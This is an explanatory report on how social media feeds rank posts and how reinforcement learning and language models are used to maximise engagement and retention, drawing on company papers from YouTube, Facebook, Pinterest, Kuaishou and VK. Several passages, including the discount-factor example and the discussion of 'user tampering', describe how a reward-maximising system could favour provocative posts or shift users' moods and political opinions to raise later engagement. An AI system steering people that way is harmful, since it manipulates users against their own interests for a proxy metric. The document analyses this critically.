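# Reinforcement learning and language models in social media feeds: how engagement is maximised and what it does to users

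## How a social feed is ranked, and where reinforcement learning and language models come in

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, X, Instagram, TikTok or a similar service. The earliest feeds were chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large services now use recommender systems, which estimate how a user will respond to each available post and rank the posts by those estimates. Facebook was already sorting posts by a hand-written formula in 2010. Instagram and Twitter (now X) gave up chronological order in 2016. TikTok, which launched that same year, built its main feed almost entirely on estimates of how users would respond, with little regard for whom they follow.

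Social feeds are ranked mostly on engagement, meaning recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Critics suspect that such feeds spread low-quality material and deepen political hostility. Whether they do depends a good deal on what the software computes and how far into the future its calculations extend.

The order of posts matters because few people reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds (cited in Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

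### One request, from the tap to the screen

When a user opens the app, the service has to pick a handful of posts from a pool that can contain billions, without a noticeable delay. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for regulators and platform designers, divides this process into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

During moderation, the service removes posts that break its rules. Candidate generation then narrows the rest to a few hundred, using methods that need little computation. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, many services use an embedding, a sort of map with hundreds of dimensions on which a model places users and posts so that closeness represents shared interests. The software fetches the posts closest to the user. This step can be imprecise because it only has to avoid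 losing the good posts.

At the ranking stage, a model predicts how likely the user is to like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it and so on. It relies mainly on what the user engaged with before and what people with similar histories did with similar posts. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates a record of more than half a million videos, including the skipped ones. Even with this much data, the predictions for any single post are poor. People engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommendations on most platforms, and about one in twenty on TikTok. The models are useful because a small advantage adds up across an enormous number of posts.

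The software then merges the predictions for each post into one number, the ranking score, and sorts the posts by it. Re-ranking adjusts the sorted list for things a post's own score cannot capture. For instance, if a user often likes one author, everything by that author scores high and would fill the screen, so the software lowers the scores of that author's additional posts. It sends the top posts to the user's phone and logs what the user does with them, and the next round of training uses that log.

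### The ranking score

In its basic form the score is a weighted sum, with one term for each kind of action:

*score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the action*

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper on YouTube's ranking, give this sum as their example of the hand-designed formulas in use at Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, and X (2026) uses the same sum in its published code. Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. Post A is a holiday photograph and Post B a barbed remark about a politician, and the model has made these predictions:

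| | Like | Reply | Repost | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

With equal weights, Post A, the photograph, ranks first. If the company decides that a reply is worth ten likes and a repost five, Post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 and Post B, the remark, scores 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.54. Post B now ranks first, although the posts and the predictions about the user have not changed. The repost terms are equal and cancel out, so Post B ranks above Post A whenever a reply counts for more than two likes.

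Weights can also be negative. If Post B has a 0.005 chance of being reported by the user, and a report has a weight of −50, its score falls by 0.25, from 0.54 to 0.29, and the photograph again ranks narrowly above it.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) treats the choice of these numbers as a balance among three properties of an action. The first is "value-faithfulness", the degree to which people perform the action more often on posts they value. Likes are more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on good and bad posts alike but mostly like the good ones. The other two are how noisy the predictions for that action are and how easily authors can inflate it by adapting what they post. Moehring and colleagues point out that people comment on things they dislike as well as things they like. The formula gives a post with a reply probability of 0.04 the same credit whether the forty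 people expected to reply out of every thousand readers are pleased or angry.

In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham describes hundreds of further adjustments that working formulas make to the weighted sum, based on the type of media, the tie between user and author, or the likelihood that a post is spam. In a separate piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute on Twitter's 2023 code release, Narayanan writes that doubling a post's score may less than double its reach or more than double it, because each extra viewer's response feeds back into later predictions.

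### Why companies rank by engagement

Advertising funds most of these services, and more time on the app means more adverts and more data for targeting them. But revenue is of little help to software that must decide instantly which post to show someone. Engagement is more useful because every post shown produces immediate feedback, even if the user only scrolls past. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the abundance of this feedback is the main advantage of engagement as a target, and engagement is a proxy for what the company actually wants.

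According to Cunningham, the company ultimately wants retention, meaning that users keep coming back over weeks and months. Executives would give up a lot of clicks for more daily active users. The phrase "platforms maximise engagement" can therefore mean several things. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of objective in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The top level is company goals, such as daily active users and revenue. The second is the targets used to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group of users who never received the changes. The third is the results of A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of the service that typically run for a week or two before a launch. The lowest level is the predicted clicks and likes inside the ranking score.

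Their paper grew out of a closed workshop with staff from seven large platforms and former staff of an eighth. Several participants reported long-running experiments in which users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the service and returned less often. Cunningham puts the usual advantage of engagement ranking at 1 to 9% more daily active users and at least 10% more time spent. There is less public evidence. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent fell by 3% after ten days on a mostly chronological feed and was still falling. Users whom Twitter had kept on chronological order since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Both figures measure use of the service rather than retention, for which outsiders largely depend on insiders' reports. The comparisons also don't cleanly isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds included many terms besides engagement and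 the "chronological" ones usually kept some filters for quality and variety.

Engagement and retention have also moved in opposite directions in well-documented cases. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time; clicks dropped at first and retention rose later. Facebook removed most of the quality terms from some users' ranking formula, and after a month those users were more active, with views of posts up by about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than everyone else, so a two-week A/B test would have favoured the wrong version. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee and co-author of the workshop paper, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that it is hard to persuade a colleague that a change which hurts this month's numbers will help in two years.

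### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

The models behind the ranking score learn by supervised prediction. Engineers train them on logged cases (this user saw this post and did or did not reply) until their estimates match the outcomes. A fixed formula then uses the estimates to order the posts, and the training does not account for how that order affects the user's next visit.

Bandit algorithms try to fill this gap. They are named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might turn out better. A feed has the same problem. Suppose the model, based on ten earlier showings, gives a cooking video a 5% chance of a like and a woodworking video 3%. A ranker that always picks the higher figure will never collect the data needed to tell whether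 the 3% was bad luck. A bandit algorithm uses some showings to collect that data. However, it still treats each showing separately and assumes that what it shows today will not change the user tomorrow.

Reinforcement learning (RL) drops that assumption. It trains a system by trial and feedback to choose actions that maximise total reward over time, where each action may change the situation in which the next one takes place. Its vocabulary is small:

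- The *state* is what the system has on record at the moment of choice, such as the user's profile, recent behaviour and the available posts.
- The *action* is the system's choice, for example which posts to show and in what order.
- The *reward* is the number that training increases, usually some measure of engagement.
- The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action.
- The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts against immediate reward.

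The quantity to maximise is the discounted sum *r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*, where *r₀* is the reward now, *r₁* the reward one step later and so on. Suppose a video service can open a session in two ways. Opening A is a familiar comedy clip, which earns 1 unit of engagement now and leads to 1 unit at each of the next two steps. Opening B is the first part of a series new to the user, which earns 0.5 now and then, once the user is hooked, 1.5 and 1.5. A myopic ranker, one that looks only at immediate engagement (γ = 0), picks A, because 1 beats 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the sums are:

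*A: 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.71*

*B: 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 3.07*

Opening B is now the better choice. The comedy clip is better only when the discount factor is below about 0.62. The calculation is the same whatever makes the later rewards higher, so opening B could equally be a provocation that leaves the user angrier and more likely to reply.

*Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) describes feed curation as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state includes a partial estimate of the user's mental condition. When the user's mood and interests are part of the state, posts that change them also change later rewards, and training can favour a post because it has that effect.

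In practice, the action does not have to be a single post. The following table compares the YouTube system with one from Kuaishou, described in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023).

| | YouTube, Wu and colleagues | Kuaishou, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | The user and the candidate videos | Profile, overall habits, behaviour in the last three requests, context and candidate videos |
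| Action | An ordering of the candidates | Eight weights for the ranking score, each between 0 and 4 |
| Reward | Users' satisfaction with what they watched | A quick return to the app, together with watch time and interactions |

Both systems keep the supervised models that predict clicks, likes and watch time. RL turns those predictions into a ranking, which a fixed formula used to do. Kuaishou still uses a weighted sum, but the policy picks new weights for each request, so a reply may count for more with one user than with another. YouTube's learned component is tiny by current standards, with roughly ten thousand parameters. As in bandit methods, the system also has a small probability of moving a random candidate to the top, to gather evidence about videos it would otherwise rank low. Engineers can train such a policy with policy gradients, among other methods.

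Cai and colleagues directly compared short and long horizons, but only in a simulator they built from public logs of Kuaishou users. They trained one version of their policy to shorten the wait until the user's next visit (γ = 0) and another to shorten the waits over many visits (γ = 0.9). With the longer horizon, the average wait fell from 2.001 days to 1.961, and the share of simulated users who came back the next day rose from 59.6% to 60.1%. These differences are small and depend on how well the simulator imitates people. The discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later visits but not of later steps within a visit. At 0.95, the value Kuaishou chose for its live system, a visit ten sessions ahead still counts for about 60% as much as the present one.

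### Three uses of language technology

A feed said to "run on" a language model may use it in different ways. The most straightforward is to classify posts. The model takes a post's text and outputs a label or score, which may indicate spam, a topic, a breach of the rules, or possibly how informative or toxic the post is. X's code includes a service of this kind, named Grox, which detects spam, categorises posts and enforces policy. Such labels can be used in moderation or add terms to the ranking score. Participants in the 2024 workshop expected that generative models would in future label posts more cheaply and completely than human raters can.

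A ranker can also use the architecture of a language model without its ability to use language. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and learns which earlier items help predict what comes next. In a chatbot, the items are pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next piece. A ranker can instead process a user's history of likes, replies and shares, along with a candidate post, and output the probability that the user will like or reply to that post. X built its ranker this way, adapting the transformer code from Grok-1, a language model made by its sister company xAI. "Grok-based" therefore does not mean that a chatbot reads and judges each post. The engineers also designed the network so that a post's predictions do not depend on the other candidates in the batch.

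Finally, language models can write the posts, or the adverts and headlines that run among them. In this case, RL can treat the model's choice of words as the action and clicks or likes on the finished text as the reward. Because the model is not limited to existing posts, as a ranking policy is, training can move it towards whatever wording draws the most response.

### Measuring political polarisation

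Studies of feeds and politics mostly concern affective polarisation, which is warmth towards one's own political side combined with dislike of the other. It is distinct from disagreement over policy, since two voters may hold nearly the same views on taxation and still detest each other's party.

Researchers usually use the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the opposing party 20 has a gap of 60 points, and researchers average these gaps over a sample. The gap would shrink to 55 if this person rated the opposing party five points higher or their own party five points lower, so it helps to see the two ratings separately.

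Researchers often express a change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Cunningham and colleagues find that changes to ranking typically move broad attitudes, including polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. If the gaps in a sample had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be little more than one point on the thermometer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations at the conventional 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group, which is more than most academic budgets allow. A large experiment can still miss some effects. Many publishers report that they adjust what they produce to the ranking, but when an experiment changes only some users' feeds, publishers and politicians keep writing for everybody else's. Any effect that reaches people through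 what publishers and politicians write falls on both groups alike, so comparing the groups will miss it.

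## Company reports: reinforcement learning in working recommendation systems

Programs that play chess or Go learn by trial and error over millions of practice games. A company training a feed has no practice games, because every trial shows a real post to a real person, so it uses logs of what earlier versions of the software showed. Much of the engineering in the companies' papers on RL deals with the errors caused by learning from another system's choices.

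### Learning from an older system's logs

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender that picked videos from a catalogue of millions for YouTube's home page and the panel beside each video. The state is a list of numbers summarising the user's history, which a neural network updates as the user watches. The policy turns the state into a probability for every video. The reward depends on what the user does with a video, and is zero if they don't click on it. The engineers added up the user's rewards over 4 to 10 hours to credit a recommendation for what came after it.

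The training rule is a policy gradient, in a version known as REINFORCE:

*adjustment = Σ R × ∇ log π(a | s)*

The sum runs over logged recommendations. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to video *a* for a user in state *s*, and *R* is the total discounted reward that followed. ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to change the network's parameters to make that video more likely. The more watching that followed a video, the more strongly the update pushes its probability up. Because the probabilities must sum to one, videos with weak pushes become less likely.

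This works only if the policy in training also chose the videos in the data, which was mostly not the case at YouTube. The engineers collected data every few hours, updated the policy many times in between, and also trained it on logs from other recommenders on the site. A video that those recommenders showed ten times as often gets ten times as many pushes in training, however good it is.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate the damage with ten imaginary items. Item 1 earns a reward of 1, item 2 a reward of 2 and so on, so the best policy shows item 10 every time. The old system in the example does the reverse and shows item 1 most often and item 10 least. If training ignores this, each item's probability settles in proportion to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the logs. Four of the ten items are enough to show the result:

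| Item (and its reward) | Share of the old system's logs | Share learned without correction | Share learned with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% | 100% |

Without correction, the best item ends up no more likely to be recommended than the worst. The average reward rises from 4 under the old system to 5.5, out of a possible 10.

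The remedy is to multiply each logged case by an importance weight:

*weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)*

β (beta) is the probability that the old system would show that item to that user. Suppose the new policy starts by giving every item a 10% chance. An appearance of item 10 in the logs then has a weight of 5.5, and an appearance of item 1 a weight of 0.55. Item 10 turns up a tenth as often, but each appearance counts ten times as much, so the old system's habits cancel out.

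YouTube's engineers could not look up β because many recommenders had contributed to the logs, so they trained a second output of the same network to estimate it from the logged choices. They also simplified the weight. A recommendation affects which states come later, so the exact correction multiplies the ratios for a whole sequence of choices, and the product can become very large (ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024). Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current choice and capped it at about 20, which introduced some bias but made training steadier. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52%. They attribute this to very large weights letting a few logged videos that happened to earn high rewards dominate the training.

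Weighting cannot help with videos that the old system never showed. The recommender therefore explored, as a bandit algorithm does, by filling some of the places with videos drawn at random from those ranked just below the top.

### Choosing a page instead of a single video

A policy with these corrections learns to find the single best item and put nearly all its probability there. YouTube shows a page of videos at a time, so the runners-up matter too. Chen and colleagues treat the page as *K* independent draws from the policy. The chance that a video appears at least once is then 1 − (1 − π)^K, and training should raise this chance instead of π itself. Differentiating it with respect to π gives an extra multiplier for each logged case:

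*K × (1 − π)^(K−1)*

The live system uses *K* = 16. At this value, training multiplies the push for a good video by almost 14 when the video has only a 1% probability, and by less than 0.1 once it reaches 30%. Training then barely raises its probability further, since the video will very probably be on the page anyway, and this leaves more probability for other good videos.

A second simulation has ten items and two places to fill. One item is worth 10, another 9 and the remaining eight are worth 1 each. The ordinary correction puts almost all the probability on the item worth 10, so it no longer distinguishes the item worth 9 from those worth 1. With the multiplier, the policy settles where 10 × (1 − π₁) equals 9 × (1 − π₂), which gives the best item a probability of about 53% and the second about 47%. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on a page and that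 a video's value does not depend on its neighbours. Neither assumption is quite true, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for the first, but without such assumptions the policy would have to choose among every possible combination of videos.

YouTube tested each change live against the version without it. Using random draws for 5% of users and training on the resulting data raised watching time by 0.07%. The importance weight nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most heavily suggested videos. It did not significantly change total watching time, but it raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. The top-K correction raised watching time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%.

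Chen and colleagues interpreted the 0.53% increase in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. But users spent the same total time watching, so they spent less time on each video on average, which could also mean they were giving up on videos sooner. In the top-K test, the number of videos viewed fell, and YouTube adopted the top-K change as well.

Each test started from the system left by the previous one, so the percentages do not add up to a total gain from RL. The tests also do not measure the value of looking ahead, because the control and test versions shared the same reward function and neither was compared with a myopic recommender. They show that correcting the data helps a recommender that already counts several hours of reward.

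### Facebook's notifications

Facebook did compare RL with the older approach in a simpler setting, the choice of whether to send a notification to someone's phone. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the software, which the company built for RL and also used for other tasks. The earlier system filtered notifications using a score, like those used to rank feeds, based on the predicted chances of a click and of "meaningful interactions". It could not account for effects that appeared long after the decision, or for what the user would have done without the notification.

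The replacement used deep Q-learning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, class this among the value-function methods, which learn how good each action is and derive the policy from that, whereas REINFORCE adjusts the policy directly. Q(s, a) stands for the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well from then on. A neural network estimates it, and training moves each estimate towards a target:

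*target = r + γ × (the highest Q in the next state)*

Facebook's system has two actions, send and drop. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification. The system sends a notification if Q(send), the predicted long-term reward for sending it, exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. For a user who was about to open the app anyway, both values are high and the difference is small, so the system drops the notification. The engineers continually adjusted the threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to that of the old system, which makes it less likely that the gains came from sending more.

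In the live test, the new policy at first performed about as well as the old one, then did better as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figures. A second model, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data and raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity. The paper does not include a discount factor for either model.

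Horizon also includes a check that engineers can run before training to test whether any recorded feature of the user's state both responds to the system's actions and predicts the reward. If no feature does, planning ahead has no benefit and a bandit algorithm will do just as well. So RL has an advantage only where the company's choices change people in some way that affects later reward. That change could be a new habit of opening the app, but it could also be a new political opinion, which is why there is worry about user tampering.

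### Recent systems

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects. Pinterest already had a supervised model, trained on 700 million sessions in its video feed, that predicts whether a user will watch a video, save it, hide it or leave. The engineers used this model to simulate users. A policy picks a video, the model predicts the user's reaction, and the process repeats until the model predicts that the user has left. The reward for each video is the predicted probability of a save, and nothing that happens after the session ends is counted. With a discount factor of 0.75, a save five videos later counts for 24% of a save now, and one ten videos later for 6%.

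Pinterest then ran the trained policy in an A/B test on 40 million users. Long watches, meaning videos watched for at least ten seconds, rose by 15.81%, all watches by 8.85%, saves by 3.69% and sessions with at least ten interactions by 4.71%. Watching rose much more than saving, even though saves were the only thing in the reward. A likely reason is that a user who leaves can't save anything more, so anything that keeps the session going can increase the reward.

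The 15.81% figure comes from a comparison with a ranker that sorted videos only by the predicted probability of a save. Ben Ayed and colleagues chose this ranker so that both versions would pursue the same goal, which is a fair way to isolate the effect of looking ahead. But production feeds usually combine many predictions, including watch time, and a policy that lengthens sessions would probably gain less over one of those. The live results also omit hides, which fell by 2.5% in the simulator, so it is unclear whether real users hid fewer videos too.

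Another team at Pinterest pursued a similar goal without RL. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting return to the site. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase. Skimming many topics was negatively related to it after the researchers adjusted for how many posts people had seen, although the unadjusted relationship was positive.

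The team turned these findings into what it calls downstream rewards. When a user taps a post to enlarge it, the software adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the session, giving less credit to later ones. The ranking model learns to predict this sum just as it learns to predict a click, and the prediction becomes another term in the ranking score. A separate term lowers the score of posts that people are likely to open and leave almost immediately. The team also changed training to give double weight to posts that users engaged with outside their established interests.

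Each live test on Pinterest's home feed covered 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The reward for deeper sessions raised time spent by 0.10%, weekly active users by about 0.1%, and "successful sessions" (those with at least one action such as a save, search or click) by 0.36%. The penalty for abandoned posts raised time spent by 0.35%, and users hid and reported fewer posts. The paper also describes a failed launch, which few company papers do. An earlier version of the penalty counted any visit of under one second as abandonment. Overall figures improved, but a longer measurement found that less regular users, the people a service is most likely to lose, were engaging less and coming back less often. Shortening the limit to half a second for those users removed the problem.

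Kuaishou has extended the horizon furthest. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) treat each pair of user and author as a separate sequence. The next step comes when the user next encounters that author, whether an hour or a month later. Separate networks learn the long-term value of clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts (virtual presents that viewers pay for during live streams). The policy's action is a number that scales the existing ranking score of that author's post up or down.

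Months may pass before a pair meets again, and Kuaishou's stored histories are too short to cover such gaps. The engineers could match successive meetings in only 47% of cases, so they trained another model to predict the pair's next state, and the RL system learns from that prediction. This gives the method a long horizon in principle, but its long-term estimates are only as good as the model that predicts the missing states.

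Each live test gave the new system to 20% of users. On the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's sister app, more than 20 million people received it between July and October 2024. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and streamers gained 8.28% more new followers. On Kuaishou's main short-video feed, in November and December, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. On a service with 400 million users, that retention gain would be 84,000 people in a week. Li and colleagues write that a gain of this size reflects "millions of additional active users", which can't be right for any single week, since even one million would require nearly five billion users.

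The same work suggests that simulators can be a poor guide to live results. In a simulator built from public Kuaishou data, the new method produced more than six times as much watch time per session as an ordinary ranking model. On the live feed, the gain was about an eighth of one per cent. The two comparisons differ because the live system only adjusts scores that many other models have already refined, but the gap is still very large. Pinterest's simulator underestimated the gain, predicting a 9.1% rise in long watches where the live test found 15.81%.

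In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian technology company VK restore part of what YouTube's method left out. Their importance weight multiplies the ratios for up to ten successive choices instead of one. They trained the policy on a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service, and they report no live test. The reward is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of a track that the user heard. The discount factor is 0.9 and the horizon is one listening session.

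Matveev and colleagues estimated the policy's reward in three ways without showing it to users. The estimate was 10% above the best supervised alternative when they reweighted the logs, 0.2% above when they used a model of user reactions, and 2% above when they combined the two methods. By the combined method, ten ratios did slightly better than one (0.631 against 0.625). RL came out ahead in all three estimates, but the largest gain was fifty times the smallest. Matveev and colleagues say that such estimates cannot fully replace an A/B test.

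### How far ahead these systems look, and how much of a feed they run

| System | What the method controls | How far ahead training counts reward | Outcomes in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Chen and colleagues | One of many sources of candidate videos | 4 to 10 hours | Watching time, videos viewed |
| Facebook, Gauci and colleagues | Whether to send a notification | No figure given | Activity, interactions, clicks on notifications |
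| Pinterest, Ben Ayed and colleagues | The order of candidate videos | Mostly the next few videos, never past the session | Watches, saves, session depth, diversity, fairness |
| Pinterest, Wang and colleagues | Extra terms in the ranking score, and training weights | The rest of the session | Sessions, time spent, active users, saves, hides, reports |
| Kuaishou, Li and colleagues | A multiplier on the ranking score | Later meetings of the same user and author, however far apart | Watch time, retention, follows, gifts, revenue |
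| VK, Matveev and colleagues | Candidate tracks | The rest of the session | None |

Most of these systems are trained to count only rewards from the same session or day. The exceptions are Kuaishou's two systems (this one and the earlier one that Cai and colleagues built around return visits) and perhaps Facebook's notifications. So the claim that RL lets a feed pursue engagement "over weeks" is true of some published systems but not most. Among the systems with short horizons, only Pinterest's downstream rewards were reported with a live measure of whether people kept returning, the number of weekly active users.

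RL also plays a small part in these systems. In nearly every case, supervised models predict what users will do, and RL adjusts the result at one point. YouTube's RL recommender supplied candidates to a separate ranking model. Kuaishou's policy rescales a score from supervised models for a list of fewer than 300 posts. RecoMind's policy set the whole order, but it started from the supervised model's weights, trained against that model's predictions and chose from candidates that another system had found. Matveev and colleagues add that even in OneRec, a newer Kuaishou system that generates its recommendations, RL mostly aligns the output with the ranking model's scores and does not optimise for long-term reward.

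No company publishes a breakdown, but the typical large feed appears to use mainly supervised prediction, with little or no RL. Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote in 2025 that RL in recommenders of this size "remains scarce", which they attribute to the huge number of possible actions and the cost of rebuilding existing software. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that RL methods in general are brittle, need a great deal of data and react badly to small changes in their settings.

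A thin layer of RL can still have a large effect because it acts on the final score. A policy that picks the weights or the multiplier determines which goal the predictions beneath it serve. A feed can also favour long-term outcomes without RL. Pinterest uses downstream rewards to train an ordinary supervised model on what happened after each post, so posts that tend to start long sessions rank higher. When engineers retrain the model on logs from the changed feed, the process repeats, and the outcome can come close to what Q-learning would produce. A feed's reward and time horizon are therefore more useful for judging its possible side effects than whether it uses RL.

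### What the companies measured

These A/B tests are very good evidence about engagement. Random assignment rules out keener users happening to get the new version, and the samples are large enough for YouTube to detect a 0.07% change in watch time. No academic experiment is nearly as precise. Together, the tests provide solid evidence that crediting posts for what happens later in a session, or the next time a user encounters the same author, causes people to use a service somewhat more.

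The size of the gains is harder to judge, because the companies choose what to publish. Outsiders cannot count the RL projects that failed and were never written up, so the published gains are probably larger than usual. The papers are also selective about which results they include. Wang and colleagues state that every figure they report is statistically significant, so readers cannot tell which other measures showed no significant change. RecoMind reports "no change" in diversity and fairness but gives no numbers or definitions.

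Brief tests on small groups may also miss part of the effect, good or bad, of a system that learns. YouTube gave each new version to a small share of users and trained it on logs that came almost entirely from everyone else. After a full launch, the same version would learn from the results of its own choices. Facebook's notification policy became better at raising activity as it learned in this way.

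None of the five live studies measured users' opinions, their wellbeing or whether they regretted the time they spent. Several of the papers use the words "satisfaction" or "enjoyment", but their figures are counts of clicks, saves and minutes. The closest data to a complaint is Pinterest's record of hidden and reported posts. Kwai's revenue rose 38.64% in an experiment that optimised for follows and paid gifts, but Li and colleagues do not report whether the people who sent the gifts were later glad they had.

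Pinterest's test included 40 million users, enough for a survey to detect a small shift in political attitudes. Detecting such a shift takes about 6,300 people per group, and the survey would have reached that number if one in 3,000 users had answered it.

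## Company reports: Kuaishou's generated feed, trained on watch time

In the systems described so far, a chain of models picks posts from a list. In 2025 Kuaishou began replacing this chain with OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations much as a chatbot generates a sentence. The company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describe two versions of the model and give their reward formulas. Both reports also show what happened to viewing, comments and new videos when engineers changed the formulas.

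Kuaishou built OneRec partly to cut costs. The old system used more than half of the feed's serving compute to move and store data. The team puts OneRec's running costs at 10.6% of the old system's.

### From a video to a three-part code

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. Kuaishou has billions of videos and keeps adding more, so it cannot give each one its own vocabulary entry. OneRec instead gives each video a semantic ID, a code of three numbers that runs from a broad category to a narrow one. The first version builds the code in three steps.

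First, a model that handles both text and images takes in the video's caption and tags, a transcript of its speech, the text on screen, the cover picture and five frames. It turns them into lists of numbers, which a smaller network compresses. The engineers then train this compressed description on two tasks. One makes the descriptions similar for videos that appeal to the same users. The other requires a language model to reproduce the caption from the description, so that the description retains the video's content. In the team's examples, a description based only on users' viewing habits matched a video on flower arranging with one on painting, while a description based only on content matched two videos because both happened to show fruit.

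The last step turns the description into a three-part code. An algorithm sorts all videos into 8,192 clusters, and the number of a video's cluster becomes the first part of its code. The algorithm then subtracts the cluster's centre from each description, sorts what remains into another 8,192 clusters to get the second part, and repeats this for the third. A clip of a street vendor frying dumplings might get the code (412, 87, 5310), where 412 covers food, 87 narrows it to street cooking and 5310 narrows it further. There are about 550 billion possible codes, so most of them aren't assigned to any video.

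To recommend videos, a transformer takes as input the user's profile, their last 20 videos, 256 videos they responded to well and a summary of up to 100,000 older ones. It outputs a probability for every first number in a video's code, then for every second number given the first, then for every third given the first two. If the three parts of the dumpling code have probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the whole code has their product, 0.0001, as its probability. A search procedure keeps the most probable partial codes at each step and ends with 512 complete ones.

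The engineers first trained this model on roughly 100 billion examples of videos that Kuaishou had shown to people. This taught the model to imitate the older recommender, including its mistakes, so the team then used RL to improve on it. The first version of OneRec is therefore trained like a language model, although the part that picks videos does not process text.

### The first version's three rewards

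For 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos and a second model scores each one. Training then compares each score with the rest of the group:

*advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

Suppose a group has only four videos, with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. A policy gradient raises the probability of the last video's code and lowers that of the first. The reward is a prediction of how the user would react to each video, and nobody watches the videos during training. It doesn't count what the user does after that video, so the discount factor is in effect zero.

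An earlier prototype, described in *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also used a scoring model. A feed shows a person one list per request, so there is no record of how they would have responded to another. The prototype therefore generated several lists, and the scoring model, known as a reward model, picked the best and the worst for training. Watch time rose by 1.6% in a live test.

The main reward in the first full version is the P-Score, or preference score. It replaces the usual weighted sum with a neural network that takes in the same kinds of prediction, along with information about the user and the video, and outputs one number. The combination can differ from user to user. The network learns from all the recorded actions at once, so engineers still have to decide how much each one counts, such as a comment relative to a like. They now set these weights when training the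 reward model instead of in the ranking formula.

A scoring model also has a practical benefit, because it can grade any video. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied training that rewards a model only for generating the exact item the user chose next. If the model gets the first part of the item's code wrong, the attempt scores zero whatever follows. When every attempt scores zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. This happened with more than 70% of their training examples, until they gave the model the first part of the code as a hint in the hard cases.

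The second reward, the format reward, corrects a problem caused by the first. After RL, fewer than half of the codes that OneRec generated belonged to a real video. The team attributes this to the way training lowers the probability of low-scoring videos. Most of the probability taken from them moves to the video that is already most likely, and many valid codes end up about as unlikely as meaningless ones. The engineers therefore added a reward of 1 for a valid code and 0 for an invalid one, applied to five out of every 128 generated codes.

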